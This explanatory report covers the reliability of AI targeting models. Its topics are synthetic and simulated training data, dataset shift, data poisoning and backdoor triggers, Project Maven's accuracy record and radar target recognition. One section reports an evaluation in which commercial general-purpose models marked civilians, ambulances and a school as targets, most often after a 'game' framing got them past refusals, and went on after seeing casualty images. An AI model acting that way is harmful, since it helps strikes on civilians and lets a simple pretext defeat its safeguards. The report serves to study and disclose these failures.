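# Simulated training data, compromised datasets and the reliability of AI targeting models in the field

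## How a targeting model is trained and how its data can mislead it

A targeting model is a machine-learning model that detects, identifies or ranks possible military targets, or helps plan an attack on them. Much of the research is on automatic target recognition (ATR), the task of classifying an object such as a tank or a missile launcher from sensor data without a human analyst. Armed forces want these models because their satellites, drones and radars produce far more imagery than people can review.

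Developers train a modern targeting model to tell a launcher from a lorry by giving a neural network thousands of labelled images, rather than by writing a rule. An algorithm adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. Flaws and gaps in the images carry over into the model, often without lowering the scores developers use to judge it. Real images of enemy equipment are scarce, so developers often make artificial ones, and an enemy has a reason to tamper with either kind.

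### Collecting and labelling

Engineers use the term "data pipeline" for the chain that runs from collecting, labelling and storing data to training, retraining and deploying the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, divides the life of an AI system into six stages: planning, collecting data, building the model, verifying it, deploying it and monitoring it in operation.

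A launcher detector from the University of Missouri illustrates most of these stages. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's effort to find anti-aircraft missile sites along the coast of south-east China. They trained one network to recognise a whole site and others to recognise its parts, including the transporter-erector-launcher, the vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. For the launcher network, they gathered 2,733 overhead images containing a launcher and 2,272 of nearby ground without one, each covering a square 32 metres across. All the images came from sites outside the planned search area.

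Labelling each image takes judgement. Launchers move, so a list of sites from last year may point to an empty pad. Crews cover launchers with nets, and armies build decoys. Labelling also needs people and software that many defence organisations lack. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, cites a survey in which only 13 percent of active-duty US personnel said that their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

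Several thousand launchers is a lot by military standards. Chinese air-defence sites stand in the open, where satellites can photograph them. Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues, in *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI*, give three reasons why most developers of military models have less data: access is restricted, acquiring it is expensive, and the appearance of the threat keeps changing. Militaries hide their launchers, and an opponent who photographs one tends to classify the picture. Recording one vehicle from every angle, in snow and in dust, by day and in infrared, would take many flights, and a new camouflage net or a refitted chassis would then put part of the collection out of date. Existing footage often doesn't supply the missing views, because drones gather it as a by-product of their missions. Deng points out that a high-flying drone records steep views that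 may be of little use to a drone flying low.

### Three ways of making synthetic data

Developers who lack measured data, which a real sensor records from real objects, can produce synthetic data instead. *Synthetic Environments for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)* (Rao, de Melo and Krim, 2021), a US Army Research Laboratory report, lists three types of technique.

A physics simulation computes what a sensor would record. For an infrared camera, the program needs the temperature of the engine deck, the heat the paint gives off, and how much infrared the air in between absorbs. For radar, it needs data on how each surface of the vehicle scatters the pulse. This approach suits sensors whose images do not resemble photographs, but developers often have to write the simulator themselves, which takes a long time.

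Rendering works as it does in films and video games. An artist or engineer builds a three-dimensional model of the launcher, places it in a virtual landscape, and uses software to draw it from thousands of camera positions. Off-the-shelf software can do this for ordinary colour images. How useful the images are depends on how detailed the model is and how much the scenes vary. A thousand renderings of one launcher in one desert are little more useful than a hundred. Rendering overlaps with physics simulation, since careful rendering also models light.

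Generative models learn the statistics of images from examples rather than working from an explicit scene. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into short numerical codes and rebuild them, and can then produce new images from new codes. Diffusion models, which have largely displaced both, train on real images to which developers have added noise step by step. The network learns to predict the noise, so it can start with pure noise and remove it until an image remains. General-purpose diffusion models have trained on billions of captioned pictures from the web, but as Fokkinga and colleagues note, few of those show military equipment. Developers must therefore either tune the model further on military examples or use it only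 for part of a picture, such as the background behind a real vehicle. The method also does not ensure that a generated vehicle has the right number of wheels or missile tubes.

The program that places a launcher in a simulated scene also records its position, so it can label the image correctly without manual work. Rao and colleagues reported in 2021 that no systematic method gave any assurance that synthetic training data would improve real-world performance. Fokkinga and colleagues, writing later, cite studies in which adding simulated images did improve results, especially where real samples were few. How realistic an image looks to people is an uncertain guide to its value for training, because a network may rely on features that people don't notice.

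### Training and testing

A network of the kind that Cannaday and colleagues used takes in the brightness of every pixel and uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score between 0 and 1 for "launcher". Training compares the score with the label, computes a penalty for the difference, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The Missouri team also enlarged its collection by generating hundreds of rotated and slightly shifted copies of each image. These copies teach the network to recognize launchers in different orientations, but they can't show it a type of launcher or a season that is missing from the originals.

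The team used five-fold cross-validation for testing. They divided the images into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Several measures summarise a detector's performance on such a test.

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right. It is misleading when targets are rare. If one image in 10,000 shows a launcher, a program that always outputs "no launcher" is 99.99 percent accurate. Recall is the share of real launchers that the model finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of launcher-free images on which it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The F1 score, a common summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. On its held-out images, the launcher network reached a recall of 99.7 percent, a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent and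 an F1 of 99.55 percent.

Those measures suit a model that answers yes or no about a ready-made image. A detector that draws boxes around objects in a large scene needs another measure, mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the object's true outline by more than a set amount, often half. The evaluator ranks all boxes by the model's confidence, then moves down the list and plots how precision falls as recall rises. The area under this curve is the average precision for one type of object, and mAP is the mean across all types, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because mAP averages over many confidence thresholds, it does not show how many false alarms occur at the threshold a commander uses.

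Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model correctly identifies about nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9. Two models with equal accuracy can differ widely in calibration, which matters when an operator treats a score of 0.9 as a reason not to look again.

### From the test to the coastline

The Missouri team's site detector had an F1 score of 99.4 percent in cross-validation. The team then ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of coast. The software cut the imagery into 19.7 million overlapping tiles, kept those that scored 0.9 or more, and grouped neighbouring tiles into 354 candidate sites. These included all 16 known missile sites, and the other 338 were false alarms, so recall was 100 percent and precision was 4.5 percent.

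Rarity explains most of this collapse. Let p be the share of images that contain a target, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

One image in five in the team's training set showed a missile site. At that rate, the recall of 99 percent and false-positive rate of 0.25 percent from cross-validation give a precision of 99 percent. If only one image in 10,000 shows a site, the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision of about 4 percent. On the coast, the detector flagged 2,079 of the 19.7 million tiles, or about one in 9,500, compared with a false-positive rate of one in 400 in cross-validation (though not necessarily at the same threshold). It still produced many false detections because it searched so much empty ground. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000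 square kilometres of detailed imagery. Calibration also worsened on the coast. Every candidate site contained at least one tile with a score of 0.9 or above, but fewer than one candidate in twenty was real.

The team reduced the false alarms by checking each candidate for launchers, missiles and pads. One combination kept all 16 sites and left 39 false alarms, while another lost one site and left 11. These figures probably overstate performance a little, since the team compared more than 200 combinations on the same 16 sites and reported the best. Recall in the field can also be measured only against targets that somebody has already found, and two of the 16 sites were unknown until an earlier search of the same coast, reported by Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*.

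A change in rarity is easy to correct for, because anyone can put a new p into the formula. Changes in r and f are harder, and understanding them requires separating error on the training distribution from error in the field. If P is the source of the training images and Q is the conditions of use, the first is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer on a new image drawn from P, and the second is the same probability for an image drawn from Q. A test set that developers hold back from the training collection is a sample from P. If a model gets 20 of 2,000 such images wrong, its error on P is very likely between 0.6 and 1.4 percent. Testing on 20,000 images from P would narrow that range further, but it would not narrow the range for the error on Q.

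Suppose one launcher detector relies on the shape of the missile tubes and another relies partly on the concrete pad beneath the vehicle. If every launcher in the collection stands on a pad, and no other image shows a pad, the two detectors give the same answers on every image from P and get the same test score, however large the test. They give different answers for a launcher on a forest track. No calculation on the test results can distinguish them, because the test includes no images on which their answers differ.

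The Missouri experiments offer limited evidence of this. When the team added empty pads and missiles without launchers to the "no launcher" images and retrained the network, the share of launchers it missed in cross-validation rose from 0.3 to 2.5 percent. The original score was partly due to easy comparisons. On the coast, parts detectors with this harder training generally improved the F1 score for missile sites but lowered recall. The team's interpretation is that the training in effect taught the detector to ignore the background. Background helps identify launchers that sit on pads, but it would help much less if an enemy had moved the launchers into the trees.

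### Four faults in the data

A model can meet trouble in the field for several reasons that look alike from outside, and they call for different remedies.

The reality gap is the difference between simulated and measured data that lowers a model's performance when it is trained on one and used on the other. Deng writes that these differences are often subtle and that sophisticated models learn to exploit them. If a renderer draws slightly too clean an edge around every vehicle it inserts, a network can score perfectly on rendered images by detecting clean edges. Testing the network on other images from the same renderer will never reveal that it relies on those edges.

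Dataset shift is a broader term that covers any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. It can affect models trained only on genuine, correctly labeled images. The rarity of missile sites on the coast was one example. Another is a change in viewing angle. Deng recounts a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which a classifier did worst on pictures taken from directly overhead, probably because its training images were taken from the ground. In a US Air Force trial, a missile detector's accuracy fell to about 25 percent after a similar change.

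Data contamination means wrong, outdated or mislabelled data in a dataset, whether or not anyone intended it. It is usually accidental, as when a tired analyst labels a fuel truck as a launcher, a unit's old coordinates stay in the dataset after it moves, a sensor wears out, or the same picture is stored twice. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels without a single training error and then failed on test data. A clean test set will therefore reveal gross mislabelling, but not an error that the test labels share. If the analysts mistook a certain crane for a launcher throughout the collection, the test will count the same mistake by the model as a correct answer. Duplicates can also inflate the test score, because the model may have memorised an image that appears in both the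 training and the test set. The NSA guidance calls for training and evaluation sets without overlap and warns that near-duplicates are harder to find than exact ones.

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A false label has the same effect on the weights whether someone entered it by mistake or deliberately, but an attacker can choose which labels to falsify. Zhao and colleagues report work in which flipping a small, well-selected set of labels did far more damage than flipping labels at random.

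### What a poisoner may want

The standard way to classify poisoning attacks is by the attacker's aim, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Examples of these attacks differ greatly in how easily a defender would notice them.

An attacker may try to ruin the whole model, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Enough false labels on the launcher images would make the army's detector unusable. This kind of poisoning is the easiest to detect because precision, recall and accuracy all drop on an ordinary test. The army loses time and money but is unlikely to send the model to the front.

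Targeted poisoning aims to cause one chosen error, or a few. Suppose an enemy wants the model to miss a single launcher with an unusual shelter beside it. He gets several images into the training data that the network processes much like images of the launcher, but that are labelled "no launcher". In the clean-label version, he leaves the labels alone and alters the pixels of correctly labelled images, too slightly for a reviewer to notice, until the network processes them that way too. The model then misses that launcher but performs normally on other images. An ordinary test will almost certainly not include an image of that launcher, and NIST describes these attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

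A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. BadNets, the first attack of this kind on image classifiers, added a small patch to some of the training images in 2017 and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The network learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Against the launcher detector, the patch might be a shape painted on the roof and the class "no launcher". Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The usual test score doesn't change because, as with the two detectors and the concrete pad, the backdoored model and a clean one differ only on images that are missing from the test.

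NIST observes that a backdoor attack requires control over the data both in training and in use, when somebody must put the trigger in front of the sensor. The second condition is an obstacle in many civilian settings, but an army that wants to hide its own launchers can meet it by painting the trigger on them. Face-recognition experiments with sunglasses and earrings have shown that physical objects can work as triggers. Getting access to the training data remains hard. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering the model's weights or code, which is a different attack that inspecting the dataset would not reveal.

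In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its input so that something that should trigger an alarm does not. In laboratory versions, researchers compute a faint pattern that changes the model's answer. Methods outside the laboratory may be cruder. In a study, cited by NIST, of attempts to get past a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images. Camouflage is also a form of evasion, and it long predates neural networks. In the field, a painted roof that defeats a detector could be either evasion or the trigger of a backdoor, depending on whether someone had planted a backdoor in the model. Clean training data and an honest supplier would rule out a backdoor but would not prevent evasion.

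### Retraining

After deployment, the launcher detector slowly gets worse as camouflage and equipment change, so its owners collect new images from the field and retrain it. The NSA guidance calls for fresh verification each time new data enters the model, and for giving that data the same protection as the original set. An enemy can partly predict this retraining. NIST describes the problem for software that monitors industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings to keep up with normal wear. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor while they collect those readings can teach the software to accept the readings of a later, real attack.

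The guidance also offers a rule of thumb that gradual decline suggests drift, its term for dataset shift over time, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. This fits attacks meant to ruin the whole model, but it fits war less well. An enemy can change the appearance of every launcher in a week without tampering with any data, and a backdoor causes no decline until the attacker uses it.

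## US field tests of target recognition

Accuracy can fall abruptly even when no one has attacked the data. The best-known American case is an experimental missile detector that Major General Daniel Simpson described publicly in 2021. Simpson was then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

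### The 2021 Air Force test

The detector performed well on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly straight above. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent". The detector's stated confidence was about 90 percent, which worried him more than the low accuracy. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

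The reported cause was a change of sensor and angle, so the test is evidence about dataset shift, not simulation. Simpson spoke of two sensors and mentioned no simulated images. The two subjects are easy to confuse because Defense One also discussed synthetic data as a way around the shortage of missile pictures. A later Military Times account said the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", which suggests a move from the laboratory to the battlefield that Simpson did not describe.

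The test also can't show how much of the fall each change caused, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The angle is a plausible cause, given the Army experiment that Deng recounts, in which a classifier did worst on overhead pictures. But a new sensor can alter resolution and contrast, and a program trained only on scenes with one missile may miscount several or merge them. It is also unclear whether the 25 percent measures recall, precision or something else, and Simpson's "maybe about" suggests the figure is rough.

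Engineers call such a program brittle. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that programs become brittle when their training data has too many images of one kind or from one vantage point, and too few of others.

### Why confidence stays high

A high confidence score on unfamiliar data sounds like a malfunction, but it follows from the way a network computes the score. In a simple yes-or-no detector, the last step adds up the evidence from all the features that the network has picked out of the image. Call the total z, positive for "missile" and negative for "no missile". The score is then

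score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90, and a total of 0 gives 0.50. The formula gives a score to any image, whatever it shows, and does not measure whether the image resembles the training images. If a fuel tank seen from above has the features that added up to 2.2 for missiles seen from the side, the detector gives the fuel tank a score of 0.90.

Training tends to push the totals far from zero, because the penalty keeps shrinking as the network becomes more certain of answers it already gets right. Developers can improve the calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores to match the results on held-out images, and the correction holds for images like those. Even if the Air Force had calibrated its detector perfectly on oblique views, the scores on vertical views could still have been far too high.

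In Simpson's figures, confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points. A unit can't protect itself from a gap that large by acting only on high scores, since most of the wrong answers may have high scores too. A detector that was right 25 percent of the time and reported 25 percent confidence would be weak, but an operator would know to check everything. It is unknown how common such gaps are in military models, as Simpson described only one program and gave only an average.

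### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines images, signals and other intelligence on one map and helps staff pick targets and assign weapons to them. Every US combatant command now has it.

The earliest accuracy figure for Project Maven's software is about 80 percent, for identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in late 2017. It comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits Defense One. Jack Shanahan, the general who directed the project, acknowledged at the time that the location differed from the training footage. UAS Vision quotes him on scrub brush, missing buildings and animals that the team hadn't seen in its videos, and on needing to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment.

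Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), gives a less flattering account of the software's first use, in Somalia. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so the boxes it drew flickered on and off. It also marked everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They resumed after the project sent someone to work alongside them, and on one live raid the software picked out a person in the bushes whom no analyst had spotted. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book.

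An accuracy of 80 percent and a majority of wrong detections could both be true of the same software, although the accounts may concern different sites and versions. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the model correctly labels 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and bushes as vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 percent, are wrong. People who publish Maven figures rarely specify which measure they used.

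In the most often quoted comparison, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, against 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that developed the system for targeting. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary, credits these figures to Bloomberg, whose reporter Manson had seen an unclassified demonstration at the Corps. The summary does not give a false-alarm rate, and it does not state which objects the testers used or whether analysts and software worked on the same images with the same time limit. Manson has since told The Wire China that the Maven team found it hard to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84 percent is therefore best taken as one unit's result in one set of tests.

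The summary also reports that Maven's training data overrepresented deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. Manson's book reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review. In Ukraine in early 2022, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to tell intact tanks from tanks without turrets, so staff could not use them to judge whether a strike had worked. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

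Retraining raised the models' scores again. Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the US military collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers train on them, in some cases overnight. The extent of the recovery is not public. Dataset shift is the likeliest explanation for the fall, since new examples of the right scenes reversed much of it. The recovery also depended on American satellites being able to photograph a long line of real tanks standing on an open road. An army whose models lose accuracy in the first week of a war may not get such useful images, and Manson points out that speed matters most in the opening days.

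Little of the newer information is numerical. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the system still produced ten false detections per square kilometre assessed long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 false detections. From 2023 the military collected many images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm recognising a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. On a drone boat with one camera, spray on the lens can break the tracking.

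No accuracy figure appears to be public for the version of Maven that US forces used against Iran in 2026. US Central Command has released counts of targets struck, more than 12,000 by April, but those counts don't show the error rate. The book's percentages are new to the public, and most of them describe software from 2022 or earlier. Suppliers have retrained and replaced the models many times since then, so the current ones may be much better, but the 2024 comparison doesn't show whether they are.

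### False alarms among 1,000 vehicles

As an invented example of such a fall in accuracy, suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, including 20 missile launchers. In familiar conditions, the detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 980 vehicles. After a change of season and camera, it finds 60 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other vehicles.

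| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 18 | 12 |
| Launchers missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 10 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 64 percent | 20 percent |
| Share of all 1,000 answers that are right | 98.8 percent | 94.3 percent |

Overall accuracy drops by less than five points, which a busy staff might accept, but the share of alarms that are correct falls from more than half to less than half.

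Military officials commonly answer such worries by pointing out that a person checks the result. Suppose an analyst reviews the alarms and judges 84 percent of vehicles correctly, whether or not they are launchers. The 84 percent is the figure for the 18th Airborne Corps, but applying it equally to launchers and other vehicles is an assumption, since nobody has published how those analysts' errors divided between misses and false alarms. In familiar conditions, the analyst would confirm about 15 launchers and 2 other vehicles. In changed conditions, the analyst would confirm about 10 launchers and 8 other vehicles. Review would then remove 41 of the 49 false alarms, but nearly half of the confirmed targets would still not be launchers.

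Even that is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the detector's. A lorry carrying long pipes may fool both. An analyst who only reviews alarms also can't find the eight launchers that the detector missed. Finding them would mean going back to the raw video, which is the work that the software was supposed to save.

The evidence that real reviewers do this well is so far anecdotal. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. In Somalia, too, the analysts gave up on the flickering boxes without being told to. People do catch a bad detector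 when its errors are frequent and obvious, as they were in early versions of Maven, which labelled clouds as flying school buses.

Errors are harder to catch when they are plausible or when operators work fast. In a line that Kraus quotes from the book, one officer described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026), summarising an interview with Manson, reports that operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing what the software is surfacing or why. An officer may click quickly because the detections are good, but high scores of the kind that Simpson described would encourage the officer to accept a run of mistakes just as quickly.

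Probasco reports that Army leaders hope units using Maven will make 1,000 high-quality decisions to choose or dismiss targets in an hour. The Corps's targeting cell has roughly 20 people, so each would have 72 seconds per decision if they all worked alone and did nothing else. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven, run on the same video afterwards, detected the man in under a second. The episode supports giving analysts the software but not relying on them to catch its mistakes at speed, because a person who needs 40 seconds to see a shepherd will not reliably notice in much less time that the software has missed one.

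Exercises that combine people and software are more relevant to reliability in the field because they measure the whole process. After one in October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the 18th Airborne Corps said that AI had improved accuracy and cut a decision that might have taken five hours to one hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. This result comes from a single exercise. To learn whether human review catches a failing detector, experimenters would have to degrade the detector without telling the reviewers, then count the errors they missed.

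### Commercial models and the Minab images

Maven's object detectors are specialised computer-vision models. General-purpose models, like those behind commercial chatbots, can now also mark targets in an image. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a study published by the evaluation company Vals AI on 17 November 2026, examines whether they will do so. The company states that it did not specifically evaluate accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in US military workflows.

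The evaluators, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, gave 14 models from eight developers three kinds of task. For the first, they built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and asked the models to mark targets in frames from almost 200 camera views. In the second, a longer survey task, the models reported whether people were visible at a series of locations. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then received an image of the aftermath. The third used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where US forces struck a school beside a military complex in February 2026.

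The models rarely refused. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of them identified targets immediately, and almost all did so once the evaluators told them the task was for a game. No developer's filter blocked a request. In the drone scenes, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and most continued the survey after receiving images of casualties.

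The Minab results come closest to a measure of error, because the target is known to have been a school. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked it as a target in 69 percent of trials without the game story and in 72 percent with it. Each condition had 32 trials, so the two figures differ by one trial. Three OpenAI models never marked the school without the game story. With it, GPT-6 Astra marked the school in 28 percent of trials, GPT-6 Luna in 34 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol in 41 percent.

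These percentages come from repeated trials on one place, so they measure how consistently a model marks that school. They can't be used as a false-positive rate, because they don't measure how often the model would mark schools in general. A model can also leave the building unmarked either because it declines the task or because it judges the building to be civilian. The jump in the OpenAI models' results under the game story suggests that refusal explains at least some of the cases in which they had left the school unmarked. Most of the drone-scene images were synthetic, so any error rate from them would need checking against real footage.

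When Vals AI wrote its report, general-purpose models were too slow for live targeting and too large for a drone's onboard computer. The company worries that somebody with a large archive of battlefield video could instead have such a model label it, then train a small, fast detector on the labels. That would remove much of the tedious work that slowed Maven's early years, when bored volunteers scrawled expletives on the imagery they were supposed to label. It would also copy the labelling model's mistakes into the new detector. If that model marked a school as a target, the detector would be trained on that label.

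## Radar target recognition trained only on simulated images

When Maven's scores fell in Ukraine, its suppliers needed new satellite pictures of real Russian vehicles to raise them. Simulation could let an army prepare before such pictures exist. The best-documented attempts use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes from a moving antenna into an image, by day or night and through cloud. Real SAR images of vehicles are especially scarce. A French group has trained models to recognise ten vehicles from simulated radar images alone. In 2025 its best version correctly identified almost 88 percent of the real vehicles in a standard American dataset. That is a good result on a hard problem, but the dataset dates from the 1990s, and its images are much easier to recognise vehicles in than battlefield images.

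### How a vehicle appears in a radar image

A SAR antenna on an aircraft or satellite sends out hundreds or thousands of radio pulses as it flies. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Each pulse sweeps through a band of frequencies, and a wider band gives finer detail. The smallest difference in distance that the radar can resolve is

c / (2B)

where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the band. A band 1,200 megahertz wide gives 12.5 centimetres. Position along the flight path comes from the Doppler effect, since points ahead of the antenna return a slightly higher frequency than points behind it. Software then combines the echoes into one image.

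The resulting image looks little like a photograph. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the pulses did not reach. The brightest points come from surfaces that send the pulse straight back: a flat plate facing the antenna, two plates that meet at a right angle (a dihedral), or three that form the inside corner of a box (a trihedral). A smooth plate tilted away from the antenna reflects the pulse elsewhere and may hardly show up.

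If the vehicle turns by a few degrees, different plates and corners line up with the antenna and the bright points change. They also change with the depression angle, which is the radar beam's angle below the horizontal. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(depression angle). For a tank 2.2 metres tall, that is 8.2 metres at 15 degrees and 1.3 metres at 60 degrees. The top of the turret is closer to the antenna than the ground beneath it, so it appears shifted towards the radar, and the shift grows as the view gets steeper.

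The ground and the side of a tank's hull form a corner, so a radar pulse can bounce off the ground, then the armour, and return to the antenna. Smooth tarmac makes this double bounce strong and narrow, while rough soil spreads it out. The same tank therefore has a different pattern of bright points on a road than in a field.

Small fittings matter because the radar wavelength is only about 3 centimetres. If a hatch moves 7.5 millimetres towards the antenna, the pulse's round trip shortens by 15 millimetres, or half a wavelength. The hatch's echo can then cancel another echo that it used to reinforce. So a side skirt, a fuel barrel or a turned turret can alter a radar image much more than it would alter a photograph.

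### MSTAR and SAMPLE

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the MSTAR dataset (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) in the 1990s. Its standard test covers ten vehicles. Eight are Soviet-designed fighting vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The other two are the ZIL-131 lorry and the D7 bulldozer. Researchers train on 3,671 images from a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 from 15 degrees. Each image is a small crop with one vehicle in the middle. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR. Networks trained on MSTAR's measured images now score about 99 percent.

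SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, came from the same Air Force laboratory in 2019. It pairs each measured image with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. Its usual split has 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. Five of its ten classes are also in MSTAR's standard test, and the other five are American vehicles such as the M1 and M60 tanks.

The SAMPLE dataset was built to study how simulated radar images differ from measured ones of the same vehicle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the team removed as many other differences as it could. They matched their 3D models to photographs and notes from the original measurements, down to equipment and small hatches, and copied the settings of the MSTAR radar. The remaining differences were mostly in the physics and the surroundings. For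 example, the simulated ground is flat apart from random roughness and has no rocks or plants. Even so, a network trained only on the simulated half did far worse on the measured half than one trained on measured images.

### High scores on SAMPLE

Early attempts to train on simulated radar images gave accuracies of 55 to 65 percent, though these figures are hard to compare. Ødegaard and colleagues (2016) reached 65 percent with an off-the-shelf network trained on simulated images of ships, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026). Cha and colleagues (2018) reached 55 percent after using another network to make simulated images look more like measured ones. Later teams used generative adversarial networks for the same purpose and reached almost 95 percent. However, all methods that make simulated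 images more realistic in this way need measured images to learn from, and the adversarial networks failed to improve images of vehicles they had not trained on.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, exceeded 95 percent on SAMPLE without using any measured images in training. They added random noise to the training images, switched off random parts of the network during training, and softened the labels so that training did not push the network towards complete certainty. They also averaged the outputs of several networks. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, got a similar score from a single network. They separated each simulated image into vehicle and background by brightness, then randomly varied the background. This raised the score of ResNet18, a common network, from 52 to 95 percent.

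These scores suggested that the reality gap had nearly closed, but Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) argued in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that SAMPLE made the problem too easy. The three work for Scalian DS, a French company that develops radar simulators for the defence ministry. They pointed out that SAMPLE's 3D models copy the actual vehicles in the test, with the same equipment and turret positions. An army simulating an enemy's tanks would seldom know such details.

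SAMPLE's makers had also shifted each measured image until the vehicle sat where it did in the matching simulated image. That step requires knowing which vehicle is in the picture, which is what the model is supposed to determine. Finally, SAMPLE covers only azimuths (the directions from which the radar sees the vehicle) between 10 and 80 degrees, so it leaves out the views from directly in front, behind and beside, which may be the hardest.

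To test the argument, the French team undid two of these advantages. They put the measured images back in their original positions and added other T-72s and BMP-2s with different equipment. When they retrained networks with Inkawhich's methods, the best accuracy fell from 91 to 49 percent. When they also shifted the training images at random by up to five pixels, to make the networks less sensitive to position, the best accuracy was 66 percent. (The 91 percent is an average over single networks, while the 95 percent came from averaging several networks' answers, so subtracting 66 from 95 slightly overstates the fall.) Even 66 percent was a favourable figure, because three-quarters of the simulated training images still matched the vehicles in the test and the azimuths were still limited.

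Because the team made both changes together, their separate effects are uncertain. But random shifts recovered only 17 of the 42 lost points, so much of the remaining loss probably came from the unfamiliar vehicles.

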